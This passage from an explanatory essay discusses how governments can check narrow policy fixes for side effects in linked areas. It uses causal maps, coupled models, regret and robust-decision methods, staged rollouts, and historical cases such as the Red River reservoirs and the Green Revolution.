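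Her map adds four feedbacks taken from research on militarised conservation. Poachers may move elsewhere or become more violent. Surveillance can make local people distrust rangers, who need their cooperation. Visible success attracts money that might have gone to community projects. Attacks on rangers become a reason to use more force. The example shows what a map can add to a plan, but she doesn't report a project that made a different decision because of one.

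### What can a language model add?

Within a minute, a language model can suggest dozens of links between a recommendation and other policy areas, including some in fields that none of the officials involved have studied. It is likely to suggest more if an official asks separately about water, health, trade and rural incomes than if they ask once about "risks". But when researchers asked models to draw causal diagrams, the models often added links that didn't belong.

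Each suggestion therefore needs checking. The official can ask for the mechanism, the direction of the effect, the likely delay and a source, then open the source to check that it exists and covers a similar place. A specialist from the linked area should decide whether the link belongs on the map. Where records exist, an analyst can also check whether past changes in one variable were followed by the predicted change in the other.

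Pilditch expects system mapping to remain "intrinsically human-led", because it relies mainly on people's judgement about what affects what. He suggests combining mapping with statistical methods that search data for causal links.

It helps if the specialists list the side effects themselves before they see the model's list. Suppose they list 10 real side effects and the model lists 60, of which the specialists accept 12 after checking. If 8 effects are on both lists, the ministry now knows of 14. A formula that ecologists use to estimate the size of animal populations gives a total of 10 × 12 ÷ 8 = 15 effects, which suggests that one is still missing. The formula assumes that the two lists are independent, but the model was trained on the specialists' own publications. Both lists will therefore tend to contain the well-known effects, and the true number missing is probably higher.

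### Which links deserve a model?

There are too many links between policy areas to study every one. The Sustainable Development Goals have 169 targets, which make 169 × 168 ÷ 2 = 14,196 pairs. At ten minutes a pair, one person would need about 2,400 hours to look at them all, without examining the direction of each effect or the 790,244 groups of three targets.

A few links may matter far more than the rest. Pérez-Ortiz cites an analysis of Earth4All, a simulation model of the world economy and environment, in which six of 21 proposed policies produced most of the improvement. Although this finding is about policies in one model, it is a reason to look for the few strongest links first.

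A ministry can sort the links on its map by whether the effect is large, whether it will arrive before anyone can react, and whether the government could undo it. The ratings below for the crop plan are invented.

| Link | Size | Speed | Can it be undone? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fertiliser to the lake | Large | Years | Perhaps not | Model it |
| Harvest to grain prices and farm incomes | Large | One season | Mostly | Model it |
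| Cost of new equipment to farmers selling their land | Medium | Years | Rarely | Model it |
| Grain lorries to road repairs | Small | Years | Yes | Note it and move on |

Slow effects that nobody can reverse deserve as much attention as fast ones. A test for fast effects alone would miss the harm to the lake, which may seem healthy for years.

### Modelling the links together

A coupled food–water–energy model links models of farms, rivers and power supply so that each uses results from the others. This matters when a change in one area affects another, which then affects the first.

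In an invented example, farmers pump irrigation water from a river above a hydroelectric dam. Electricity costs 5 cents a unit if they take no water. Every 8 units of water they take raises the price by 1 cent, because that water no longer passes through the turbines. The farmers use 110 units of water, minus 2 units for each cent in the price of a unit of electricity.

A farm model that assumes an electricity price of 5 cents predicts that farmers will use 100 units of water. For that much water use, the energy model gives a price of 17.5 cents, and at that price the farm model predicts only 75 units. Passing results back and forth gives about 81 units, then 80, where the two models are consistent at a price of 15 cents. The farm model alone overstated water use by a quarter and did not account for the tripling of the electricity price.

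A coupled model can still leave things out. Paulus and colleagues offer seven headings for checking models of the global food system: aim; scope and scale; uncertainty; structure and geography; people and their behaviour; the patterns that emerge as they interact; and actors and systems outside food. They compared five modelling approaches and found important gaps, especially in modelling how shocks spread and grow globally. They also warn that average projections can hide unlikely but disastrous events.

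### A change of objective on the Red River

*Rival framings* (Quinn, Reed and colleagues, 2017) shows how much a model's results depend on how it measures the things it includes. The study searched for the best rules for releasing water from the four largest reservoirs in Vietnam's Red River basin, which together hold 22.67 billion cubic metres and can generate 4,782 megawatts. The reservoirs serve three policy areas with different needs. Hydropower needs full reservoirs, flood control needs empty space to catch a flood before it reaches Hanoi, and farmers need water in the dry season.

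The team used a search that treats electricity, floods and water shortages as separate objectives instead of combining them into one score. A computer tries many release rules in a simulation, keeps the better ones, then mixes and randomly alters them to produce new ones. It ends with a *Pareto set*, a collection of rules in which none can improve on one objective without doing worse on another. People then choose a rule from the set.

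Quinn and colleagues ran this search with four different mathematical versions of the objectives. All four included hydropower, floods and water supply. These two differed most in how they treated floods:

| | "Worst case" version | "Worst first percentile" version |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated river flows | 50 runs of 20 years | 1,000 runs of one year |
| Measure of flooding | Average damage penalty over each 20-year run | Highest water level in each year, plus the time taken to recover from high water |
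| What the search tries to improve | The worst of the 50 runs | The result that only 1 per cent of years exceed |
| Hydropower | Good | Lower |
| Protection from a 100-year flood | Several rules fail | The rules succeed |

(A 100-year flood is one so high that the chance of exceeding it in any year is 1 per cent.)

The "worst case" version was meant to be extremely cautious. Its penalty rose steeply once the water at Hanoi passed 11.25 metres, to keep the river below the top of the dikes at 13.4 metres. But several of the resulting rules would still let a 100-year flood overtop the dikes, and the rules as a group favoured hydropower.

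Averaging caused the problem. Suppose one rule leads to a flood penalty of 5 in each of 20 years, and another leads to a penalty of 100 in one year and none in the rest. Both average 5, but only the second involves a disaster. The other version avoided this problem by using the highest water level in each year. It also capped the 100-year flood at 2.15 metres above the 11.25-metre mark, exactly the height of the dikes.

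Consulting the people who manage floods didn't prevent the mistake. Vietnam's flood and storm committee had suggested the penalty, and the agriculture ministry had asked for conservative rules. Quinn and colleagues found the problem by testing each set of rules against the objectives of the other three versions, using 100 times as many simulated river flows. A ministry could do the same on a smaller scale by asking for the crop plan's highest phosphorus level as well as its average.

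These results come from a simulation that assumes the river's general pattern of flow won't change. A follow-up, *Exploring how changing monsoonal dynamics and human pressures challenge multireservoir management* (Quinn, Reed and colleagues, 2018), found that a stronger monsoon and greater variation between years worsen the conflicts among the three policy areas.

### Comparing options across several futures

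The ministry can work out how each option would do in each future, even if it doesn't know how likely each future is. The payoffs in this table are invented and combine the value of food, water and rural incomes.

| Option | Lake stays clean | Heavy fertiliser use tips the lake | Fertiliser price doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive planting | 100 | −60 | 20 |
| Moderate planting | 80 | 60 | 50 |
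| Diversified planting | 50 | 45 | 48 |

An adviser who considers only the first future will pick intensive planting. An option's *regret* is the best payoff available in a given future minus the option's own payoff in that future. If the lake tips, moderate planting is the best option, with a payoff of 60, while intensive planting has a payoff of −60, so the regret from intensive planting is 60 − (−60) = 120.

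| Option | Lake stays clean | Heavy fertiliser use tips the lake | Fertiliser price doubles | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive planting | 0 | 120 | 30 | 120 |
| Moderate planting | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Diversified planting | 50 | 15 | 2 | 50 |

The *minimax regret* rule picks the option whose largest possible regret is smallest, which here is moderate planting. Pérez-Ortiz recommends this approach for deep uncertainty but accepts that it can reduce performance on the original task. In this example, the ministry gives up 20 if the lake stays clean.

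The rule isn't always the best choice. If hydrologists could give a reliable probability that the lake will tip, the ministry could compare average payoffs instead. Without the third future, intensive planting does better on average if that probability is below one in seven.

In *robust decision making*, a method that RAND researchers developed, analysts run a plan through a model under hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions and look for the conditions in which the plan fails. They then change the plan and repeat the process.

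Suppose phosphorus inflow to the model lake described earlier would be 0.05 with intensive planting, 0.045 with moderate planting and 0.04 with diversified planting. Scientists know only that the lake's loss rate, which measures how quickly it gets rid of phosphorus, is between 0.40 and 0.50. Intensive planting tips a clean lake if the rate is below about 0.435, and moderate planting does so below about 0.414. Diversified planting doesn't tip it for any loss rate in the range.

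This shows that the ministry should measure the loss rate before deciding. It also reveals a future missing from the payoff table, in which even moderate planting tips the lake. Suppose the payoffs in this future are −60 for intensive planting, −50 for moderate planting and 45 for diversified planting. The largest regret from moderate planting then rises to 95. Diversified planting, whose largest regret is 50, becomes the minimax choice, although it looked worse than moderate planting in every column of the original table.

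*Info-gap decision theory* measures how wrong an estimate can be before a plan fails, without requiring probabilities. If the best estimate of the loss rate is 0.46, intensive planting can tolerate an error of up to 0.025 and moderate planting an error of up to 0.046, nearly twice as much.

Pilditch suggests building these methods into the software through which people use language models, so that when someone asks for the best forecast, the software looks for a plan that does acceptably well in many futures. This could correct the official's narrow question. But he doesn't test the proposal, and the software would still need a model of the lake.

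### Finding options that serve several areas

A comparison can only find the best of the options it includes. IPBES's *Thematic assessment report on the interlinkages among biodiversity, water, food and health* (2025) is a useful source of further options. It assesses 71 measures for their effects on biodiversity, water, food, health and climate change, and draws on about 6,500 publications. IPBES is an intergovernmental body on biodiversity with 150 member governments, which approved the report's summary in December 2024.

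Some of these measures, such as healthier diets and restoring wetlands and forests, could benefit all five areas. Others, including offshore wind power and the operation of dams, can harm other areas if governments implement them carelessly.

A project in rural Senegal is especially relevant to the crop plan. According to UKCEH, a British centre for ecology and hydrology, it cut water pollution and removed invasive water plants that sheltered snails carrying parasitic worms. Fertiliser run-off can help such plants grow, so a farm programme may spread disease as well as algae. In a randomised trial in 16 villages, clearing the plants reduced intestinal worm infections among schoolchildren by about a third. Farmers could also use the plants as compost or animal feed.

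The IPBES list needs checking against local conditions too. It includes efficient water use in agriculture as a measure that could benefit all five areas, but the sprinklers along the Henrys Fork in Idaho saved the river almost no water.

IPBES reports that governments largely fail to meet global goals in modelled scenarios where they focus on biodiversity, food or climate policy in isolation. The results don't include an estimate of the financial cost of that failure.

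The large sums that people quote from the assessment don't measure how much coordination would save, because a government with perfectly coordinated ministries could still subsidise fishing fleets or let factories pollute. The $7 trillion a year is the amount that public and private finance puts into activities that damage nature, not the cost of the damage. About $5.3 trillion of it is private investment and $1.7 trillion is public subsidy. Another figure, $10–25 trillion a year, estimates the harm that economic activity causes but prices don't include.

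IPBES also estimates that waiting ten years would double the cost of addressing biodiversity loss, and that delaying action on climate change could add at least $500 billion a year. These costs of delay are a reason to avoid long checks as well as careless decisions.

### Introducing the measure in stages

An adaptive plan specifies in advance what officials will monitor, what result will make them change the policy and what they will then do. Pilditch recommends a version called dynamic adaptive planning, which builds monitoring into both the design and implementation of a policy. Pérez-Ortiz wants the same for AI systems, with agreed ways to modify or withdraw a system if indicators of wider harm pass a set level.

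The first stage of the crop plan should cover the whole catchment of one small lake, since a trial in one district of a large catchment could miss the harm. Officials should choose a lake that flushes at a similar rate to the others, because a fast-flushing lake could make the plan look safer than it is.

The stop signal has to come early enough to work. If inflow to the model lake jumps from 0.04 to 0.05, cutting it back to 0.04 will save the lake only if phosphorus is still below about 0.33. Fertiliser stored in the soil might keep the inflow high for, say, 10 units of time after farmers cut back.

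| Stop signal (phosphorus level) | Time until the signal | Time left before 0.33 | Is the lake saved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 9 | 27 | Yes |
| 0.30 | 33 | 4 | No |

An early signal also causes more false alarms. Under moderate planting, phosphorus in this lake settles at 0.19, so one wet spring could push it past 0.20 and stop a programme that was doing no lasting harm. Officials could require two high readings in a row, but this would add a further delay.

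Farmers who bought equipment for the new crop will resist stopping the programme, and so will the minister who announced it. The plan should therefore say who has the authority to stop it and who will compensate the farmers. It would be safer to give that authority to the river agency than to the ministry that gets credit for the harvest.

Monitoring catches only the effects that someone thought to monitor. Satellites were already recording fires in Punjab when the state passed its planting law, so a rise in November fires could have triggered a review. But officials would first have needed to identify the link between planting dates and smoke.

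### Who draws the map and sets the weights?

What a map includes depends on who draws it. If fishing families aren't invited to take part, their catch may be left out, and a computer model built from the map will give it no value. Inviting more people helps, but powerful groups can still dominate the meeting. Paulus and colleagues observe that studies of food systems are often shaped by the available data, which favours outcomes that someone already measures.

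People also have to decide how much a better harvest is worth compared with a cleaner lake. Suppose that, on a scale of 0 to 10, intensive planting scores 10 for food and 2 for water, while moderate planting scores 7 and 6. Intensive planting has the higher weighted score only if food gets more than 57 per cent of the weight. Hydrologists and agronomists can make the scores more accurate, but the weight is a political choice. A Pareto set lets people see the trade-offs before they make that choice, which is better than hiding the choice in a formula.

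The minimax regret rule has no explicit weights, but whoever writes the list of options can still influence the result. Suppose we add to the original table a reckless plan with a payoff of 210 if the lake stays clean and −200 in the other two futures. Nobody would choose it, since its largest regret is 260. But it raises the best payoff for a clean lake to 210, which makes the largest regret 130 for moderate planting and leaves it at 120 for intensive planting, so the rule now favors intensive planting. Analysts should therefore remove options that nobody would seriously consider, and check whether adding or dropping an option changes the recommendation.

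The full procedure can also take a lot of computing time. The four searches on the Red River took about 2.1 million hours, but only the last few steps need computing on that scale. Stating the scope and drawing a map might take a ministry a few days, and the regret table fits on one page.

Governments haven't used such methods much, even though advocates have promoted them for nearly eighty years. Wider adoption has mostly been in specialised work such as managing traffic and modelling epidemics. *The soft underbelly of complexity science adoption in policymaking* (Nel and Taeihagh, 2024) reviews research on the non-technical obstacles and sorts them into problems of management and cost, a lack of trust and clear communication, and ethical concerns. For example, a minister who can't follow how a model of the lake works has little reason to trust it over a confidently written two-page plan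 for more grain.

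## When is a narrow fix the right choice?

A ministry that mapped and modelled the effects of every recommendation would get little done, and delay harms people too. Herbert Simon, Charles Lindblom and Albert Hirschman each gave a reason for acting on one problem at a time.

### Many links are weak

Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, argued that many complex systems are *nearly decomposable*, with strong interactions within each part and only weak ones between parts. In a later commentary quoted in Athenarium's *Stacking dolls, hierarchies, and complex systems*, Simon and Mie Augier describe "much denser and more rapid interaction" within parts than between them.

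Psych Safety's *The Architecture of Complexity* describes his example of heat flowing through an insulated building divided into rooms and cubicles. Suppose two equal rooms average 25 and 15 degrees. Temperature differences between cubicles in the same room halve every hour, but the difference between the rooms halves only every three days. Someone who ignores the cold room will overestimate the warm room's average by about a quarter of a degree after five hours and by four degrees after a week. Even to forecast a week ahead, they need only the cold room's average, not the temperature of each cubicle.

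In the same way, an agriculture ministry can plan next month's seed deliveries without considering the lake. A fifteen-year plan has to include the lake, but perhaps only as a figure for total phosphorus.

Simon also had a reason to expect such systems to be common. *Chapter 8*, a set of university course notes, retells his story of two watchmakers whose watches have 1,000 parts. Tempus has to start again whenever the phone rings, while Hora builds stable units of ten parts and loses only the unit in hand. If the phone has a 1 per cent chance of ringing as each part is added, Tempus finishes about one watch in 23,000 attempts, while Hora completes nine units in ten. Complex things that form from stable parts are therefore much more likely to survive.

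Policy areas are a harder case, because governments decide where one area ends and another begins. *Complex systems* (2011), a blog post on Simon, points out that a business lobby may influence both a government department and a healthcare company, so it isn't part of either. *The architecture of complexity*, a commentary with the same title as Simon's paper, says Simon only hoped that such cross-cutting connections matter less.

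Whether an official can ignore a weak link also depends on how close the linked area is to a threshold. Suppose a weak link adds 0.002 to the phosphorus inflow of the model lake described earlier. If the inflow was 0.04, phosphorus rises only from 0.14 to 0.16. If it was 0.045, the same link pushes the lake past its threshold, and phosphorus eventually reaches about 2.0. The climb takes more than 100 units of model time, and the link would look negligible for most of it.

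### Small steps reveal mistakes

Lindblom's *The Science of "Muddling Through"* (1959) argues that officials can't list every goal, option and consequence before they act. In practice they compare a few options that differ slightly from current policy, try one and correct it. A small step can reveal something analysis missed, such as farmers selling the subsidised seed instead of planting it.

Lindblom also thought that most interests have a watchdog, so if a policy harms a linked area, the affected agency or group will complain and the next policy step can take account of that harm.

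Making a narrow fix in small steps works when the harm appears before the next step and somebody can still undo it. In the model lake, raising the inflow from 0.04 to 0.045 does little damage, but a second step of the same size ruins the lake, so officials who judged the second step by the first would be badly misled. The people who notice the harm may also be too far away or too weak to stop the policy, as people in Delhi were when Punjab's planting law moved smoke into November. Small steps are still safer than one large jump, because officials can measure the lake between them.

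### Warnings of harm are often false

In *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991), Hirschman describes three arguments that opponents have used against reforms for two centuries. The *perversity* argument is that a reform will worsen the problem it is meant to solve. The *futility* argument is that it will change nothing, and the *jeopardy* argument is that it will endanger something valuable society already has. A warning about a linked area is usually a jeopardy argument, such as the claim that the new crop endangers the clean lake.

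Anyone can make these arguments against any reform without knowing much about it. Hirschman accepted that reforms sometimes backfire, but thought it happened much less often than opponents claimed. Unplanned effects can also be welcome. Compulsory schooling, for example, allowed many mothers to take jobs.

A general warning proves nothing, and people who predict harm should name the link and estimate its size. But a type of warning that is usually false can still be worth checking if the harm would be permanent. Suppose a ministry is warned against 20 reforms. Each would bring a gain of 10, but one would also cause a permanent loss of 300. If the ministry adopts all 20, it ends up 100 worse off, and if it rejects them all, it gains nothing. If a reliable check costs 1 per reform, the ministry can check all 20, drop the bad one and end up 170 better off.

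### What high-yield crops achieved

The *Green Revolution* was the spread of high-yield crop varieties through developing countries from the mid-1960s. Breeders had the narrow aim of producing more food per hectare. Their short, stiff-stalked wheat and rice put more energy into grain and stayed upright when farmers applied a lot of fertiliser.

People worried that more food might simply lead to population growth, and that more profitable farming might lead farmers to clear more forest. *Two Blades of Grass* (Gollin, Hansen and Wingender, 2021) tested both concerns.

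Gollin and colleagues used the dates when international research centres first released new varieties of each crop: 1965 for wheat, 1966 for rice and maize, and 1984 for cassava. These dates had little to do with any one country's prospects. Comparing countries that adopted the seeds with countries that didn't would be unreliable, since well-run countries may adopt faster and also grow faster for other reasons.

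They first compared crops within the same country and year, across 90 developing countries. Before a release, a crop's yields followed the same trend as those of other crops. Relative to the others, they were 9 per cent higher ten years after the release and 75 per cent higher after 40 years.

They then used the crops each country's farmers grew in the early 1960s to predict how much the new varieties would raise its yields. On average, the new varieties raised yields by about 1.3 per cent a year for cereals and 0.9 per cent for root crops. A country whose food crops were 80 per cent rice and 20 per cent cassava would have gained about 67 per cent by 2010, and one with the opposite mix would have gained 37 per cent. Finally, they examined whether countries with larger predicted gains had different incomes, populations and areas of farmland.

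| Outcome in 2010 | If the Green Revolution had come ten years later | If it had never happened |
|---|---|---|
| Food crop yields | −15% | −49% |
| Income per person | −17% | −51% |
| Population | +4% (223 million people) | +18% (935 million people) |

The first column is more useful because national institutes or seed companies would probably have bred similar crops eventually. By that estimate, a ten-year delay would have cost developing countries $83 trillion by 2010, about a year of world output.

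The worry about population turned out to be wrong, because births fell by more than infant deaths did. Countries that grew mostly wheat, rice and maize already had faster population growth before 1965, which could distort the comparison, but adjusting for this made the estimated reduction in population growth slightly larger. The income estimate is also uncertain. Given its standard error, the true effect could be less than half the estimate or more than one and a half times it.

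Cropland also expanded less where yields rose more. Each 1 per cent of predicted yield gain went with about 1.5 per cent less cropland than there would have been otherwise. At the average yield gain of 44 per cent, that would mean 43 per cent less cropland, which is hard to accept as a world total. The method compares countries and leaves out changes in world prices and trade. Stevenson, Villoria and colleagues (2013) used a model of the world economy and estimated that the research kept 18 to 27 million hectares out of farming, less than 2 per cent of the world's cropland. Both estimates contradict the fear that higher yields would increase farmland overall.

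Gollin and colleagues leave environmental damage out of their totals. The new varieties yielded more with heavy use of fertiliser and water, and the rice farming that followed contributed to Punjab's falling water table and autumn smoke. Brainerd and Menon (2014) found that Indian children conceived in months when the water contained more farm chemicals had worse health. Pingali (2012), in a review of the Green Revolution, blames the environmental damage mainly on policies that encouraged farmers to overuse inputs, rather than on the seeds.

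We can't total the damage from this evidence and subtract it from the gains. But a ten-year delay would have been worthwhile only if it avoided damage worth about 17 per cent of income. If Pingali is right, governments could have prevented much of the damage by charging for water and power while still distributing the seeds.

### Small measures that are hard to reverse

Levin and colleagues also favour small steps, but want them to last. They reject "big bang" policies that require everyone to change their behaviour at once, because such policies usually fail to win enough support. When a government adopts one, the shock can make people resist or fail to comply, even if the policy is well designed. Sri Lanka's overnight fertiliser ban, which lasted less than seven months, fits this description.

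A large reform may also disappear after the next election, and small changes may go back and forth without achieving much. Levin and colleagues recommend *progressive incrementalism*, a series of small changes that build on one another. They suggest asking three questions about a measure:

1. What would make it hard to reverse immediately?
2. What would increase support over time among the people it first covers?
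3. What would bring in more people?

They consider the second and third essential. The first only buys time.

American health insurance shows how powerful this process can be. In the 1930s the government made prepaid hospital plans tax-exempt. Blue Cross membership grew from 600,000 in 1937 to over 15 million in 1945. Employers, hospitals and doctors learned to work with private insurance, which made a public system harder to introduce.

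British Columbia's carbon tax shows how a government might design a climate policy to last. The tax started in 2008 at $10 a tonne and was due to rise by $5 a year. In return, the province cut income taxes and shared revenue with towns and school boards that had committed to carbon neutrality, so they would lose money if the tax ended. This design may have helped the consumer tax last almost 17 years, until the province abolished it in April 2025.

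Levin and colleagues' advice on self-reinforcing policies seems to conflict with advice to keep measures reversible. Pérez-Ortiz, for example, wants the use of an AI system to remain provisional, with a planned way to withdraw it. Levin and colleagues acknowledge that self-reinforcing policies are as likely to worsen a super wicked problem as to solve it. The American ethanol mandate may be an example, because farmers who profit from it have a reason to defend it even if it raises emissions.

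A measure should be hard to reverse when there is good evidence that it helps and the main danger is that a later government will abandon it to avoid short-term costs, as with a limit on a well-understood pollutant. If nobody knows whether the measure's effects on linked areas will outweigh its benefits, it should be easy to reverse.

Governments can often protect the goal and leave the method open to change. For the crop plan, a law could cap phosphorus in the lake, while the seed subsidy would expire every three years unless parliament renewed it. Similarly, California's regulator drafted a plan for dealing with unexpected harm from the state's carbon market, and the plan seems to have made the market more acceptable to its critics.

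Repealing a policy also may not undo its damage. A government can repeal a fertiliser subsidy in a day, but a lake polluted by fertiliser runoff can stay murky for decades.

### Sorting problems by knowledge and agreement

Pérez-Ortiz adapts a grid by Hisschemöller and Hoppe to help decide how much checking a problem needs. The grid classifies problems by whether people understand what causes what, and whether they agree on the goals and acceptable trade-offs.

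| | People agree on the goals | People disagree on the goals |
|---|---|---|
| **Causes well understood** | Aligning turbines in a wind farm. Use ordinary optimisation. | Using cameras and AI-planned patrols against poaching. Map the system and show the trade-offs. |
| **Causes poorly understood** | Predicting how a coral reef will respond to restoration. Test plans against many possible futures. | Using AI to guide fertiliser, water and pest control on farms. Do all of this, monitor the effects and be ready to withdraw the system. |

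The poaching cameras may work as intended, but they also record local people, who may object to the surveillance. More research on animal movements wouldn't settle that dispute. With reef restoration, by contrast, most people want the reef to recover, but records from cooler seas may not show how it will respond in warmer ones.

This grid resembles TNO's, but TNO classifies systems by their complexity, while Pérez-Ortiz classifies them by how well people understand them. A complicated system with well-known physics could therefore fall in different rows of the two grids.

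Officials can put a problem in the wrong cell if they look at only one policy area. Punjab's planners broadly agreed that groundwater needed saving and knew that water evaporates faster in May. If they considered only water, their problem looked much like the wind farm's. Pérez-Ortiz partly deals with this by saying that links to other systems can add uncertainty and disagreement in any cell. But her grid doesn't show how soon harm would appear or what would be lost by waiting.

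### A rule based on four features

Before adopting a narrow fix, a ministry can ask how strongly the policy areas are linked, how quickly any harm would become visible, whether anyone could undo it, and what harm a delay would cause.

| Situation | What to do |
|---|---|
| Links are weak | Act without a wider check |
| Links are strong, but harm appears quickly and can be undone | Act, monitor the linked areas and correct mistakes |
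| Links are strong, harm is slow to appear or permanent, and waiting is cheap | Check first |
| Links are strong, harm is slow to appear or permanent, and waiting is expensive | Act on a small or temporary scale and check meanwhile |

Officials need some evidence before they call a link weak. It is usually enough to start with a short list of possible effects, have someone from each linked area review it, and ask whether any of those areas is close to a threshold.

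When rough figures exist, a fuller study is worthwhile if the expected loss it would prevent is greater than the combined cost of the study and the delay. Suppose a plan has a 5 per cent chance of permanently ruining a lake worth $400 million, and a study would reliably show whether it would do so. The expected loss is $20 million. If the study costs $1 million and the delay costs $8 million, the ministry should do the study first. But if the ministry could restore the lake for $40 million, the expected loss would be only $2 million, and it would do better to act and monitor the water.

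**Aligning turbines.** A turbine that faces straight into the wind leaves slower air for the turbines behind it. Turning it slightly can steer that air aside, so the turbine might lose 2 units of power while the others gain 5. The turbines strongly affect each other, but one operator controls them all and can quickly measure their total output. Turning them has little effect on other policy areas and can be reversed, so the operator should go ahead. Deciding where to build a wind farm is different because it may affect birds, views and neighbours.

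A fertiliser subsidy affects the harvest within one season, but a lake may take years to show damage and may never recover. Farmers and fertiliser sellers will also resist losing the subsidy. If food is plentiful, waiting a season does little harm, so the ministry should measure the lakes first. If people are hungry and the soil is very poor, it should immediately subsidise a limited amount of fertiliser per farm, starting away from vulnerable lakes. The subsidy should have an end date but shrink gradually, because a sudden loss of fertiliser can ruin a harvest.

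An emergency export ban by a small exporter may have little effect on world prices, but a ban by a country such as India can raise prices abroad within weeks. The government can lift its ban quickly, but it can't make other exporters lift the bans they introduced in response, and families who sold their animals to buy food may stay poor for years.

The harm from delay depends on how much food the country has. A government with full granaries can release grain or give money to poor households while it considers how restricting exports would affect other countries. One that faces a shortage within weeks may have to restrict exports immediately. It should then set an early expiry date and exempt food aid and purchases by countries that depend on its grain.

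The rule doesn't specify whose losses count. A minister who counts only losses to voters at home could treat the links as weak and impose the ban anyway.
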